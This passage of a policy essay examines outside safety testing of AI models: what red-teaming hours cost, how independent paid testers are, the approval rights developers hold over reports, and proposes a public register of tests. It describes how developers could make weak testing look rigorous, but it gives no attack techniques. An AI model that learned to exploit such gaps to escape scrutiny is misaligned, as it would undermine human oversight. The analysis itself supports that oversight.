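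Ranges don't stop developers from buying the cheapest hours. Anthropic's prototype bounty paid out $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour. A specialist at the hypothetical rate of $2,000 a day costs $250 an hour. A developer that had to report 1,000 hours could therefore spend about $20,000 on a public contest or $250,000 on specialists and report the same hours either way.

A developer can easily inflate the number of testing hours. The best protection is to publish the other fields next to it, including the testers' track record, their access and their tasks, so that 1,000 hours of casual work is harder to present as impressive. A developer could still hire well-known specialists and give them tasks that the safeguards were sure to block, or define success so strictly that almost nothing counted. An auditor would have to check the evidence behind the form to catch that.

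Testers could also write part of the record. Their statements have already improved system cards. UK AISI's warning about its Fable 5 results prevented a misleading comparison with GPT-5.5, and when Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, readers learned that it had not had enough time. Every outside team could add two or three sentences on whether its access and time were sufficient and which serious flaws it might have missed. These sentences would reveal no attack methods, and a developer would find them hard to fake without the testers' cooperation. Their value depends on whether the testers are free to write what they think.

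### Payment and the right to approve

Payment is the most familiar threat to that freedom. OpenAI compensates outside assessors with money, free use of its models, or both. The compensation doesn't depend on the results, but assessors may hope for another contract. The EU Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, but doesn't specify how much income from one client amounts to dependence. Losing OpenAI's work might force a firm to close if it provided 60% of the firm's income, but probably not if it provided 5%.

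Under EU rules, a financial auditor that earns more than 15% of its income from one listed company for three years in a row must tell that company's audit committee and discuss how to protect its independence. The "who paid" field could use the same figure, with testers stating whether the developer provided more or less than 15% of their income in the past year. This would tell readers more than a bare statement that the developer paid, and would reveal little about the tester's business.

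Unpaid testers can also depend on a developer for access to its next model, and may fear losing that access if they publish a harsh report. Nobody has shown that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI for such a reason, but the episode shows that access can end. The EU's approach partly solves this problem by requiring external evaluation, although developers still choose the evaluator.

Contracts can restrict testers more directly. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with third parties who assess models before release. Under one agreement, assessors may use their work for research and academic publications if the use is not commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. The assessors' own work and the terms of the agreement both count as confidential, so an assessor could not simply publish the contract to show readers how much freedom it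 had. OpenAI deserves credit for releasing the excerpts, which other testers and companies can now use for comparison.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to review publications, since a tester might misunderstand how a safeguard works or accidentally reveal an unreleased product. However, the excerpt requires approval without limiting the reasons for refusing it, so OpenAI could block a report for being embarrassing without breaking that clause. There is no public evidence that it has done so, and it has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular. A narrower clause could let the company remove specified secrets within, say, ten business days, and leave every other decision to the authors.

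Confidentiality rules for unreleased models can keep outsiders from seeing how much safeguards improved before launch. One excerpt treats the outputs of "Non-Public Models" as confidential, including versions and snapshots that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. Suppose testers break a checkpoint in May, and OpenAI repairs it and releases a different version in July. The broken checkpoint never becomes public, so its outputs can stay confidential after the launch. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets, but by then several newer generations of models will have been released. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual agreements may differ, and its contracts with red-teamers may have other terms.

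The EU Code does not clearly forbid developers from vetoing the publication of evaluators' reports. Its definition requires evaluators to be free from the developer's control "in reaching conclusions", but they could have that freedom and still be barred from publishing. When developers pass evaluators' reports to the AI Office, they must respect existing confidentiality obligations and let the evaluators keep control over publication. This stops a developer from publishing a report against the evaluators' wishes, but it is less clear whether evaluators can publish if the developer objects. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, which would allow them to do so.

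A developer's right to approve reports before publication can distort the public record even if it is rarely used. Suppose ten outside teams test a model and five find serious problems. If the developer approves all five favourable reports but only two of the critical ones, 29% of the published reports are critical, compared with 50% of all the reports written. Every published report may be accurate, but readers cannot tell that three are missing.

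Medicine had the same problem with drug trials that companies never published. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, so that outsiders can see which trials never reported results. AI developers could keep a similar public register of external tests. Each entry would need only the tester's name, the model, the subject of the test and the start date. If the model was secret during testing, the developer could add the entry after launch. If no report followed, the entry would stay on the register, marked "no results published", and anyone could ask the developer or the testers why.
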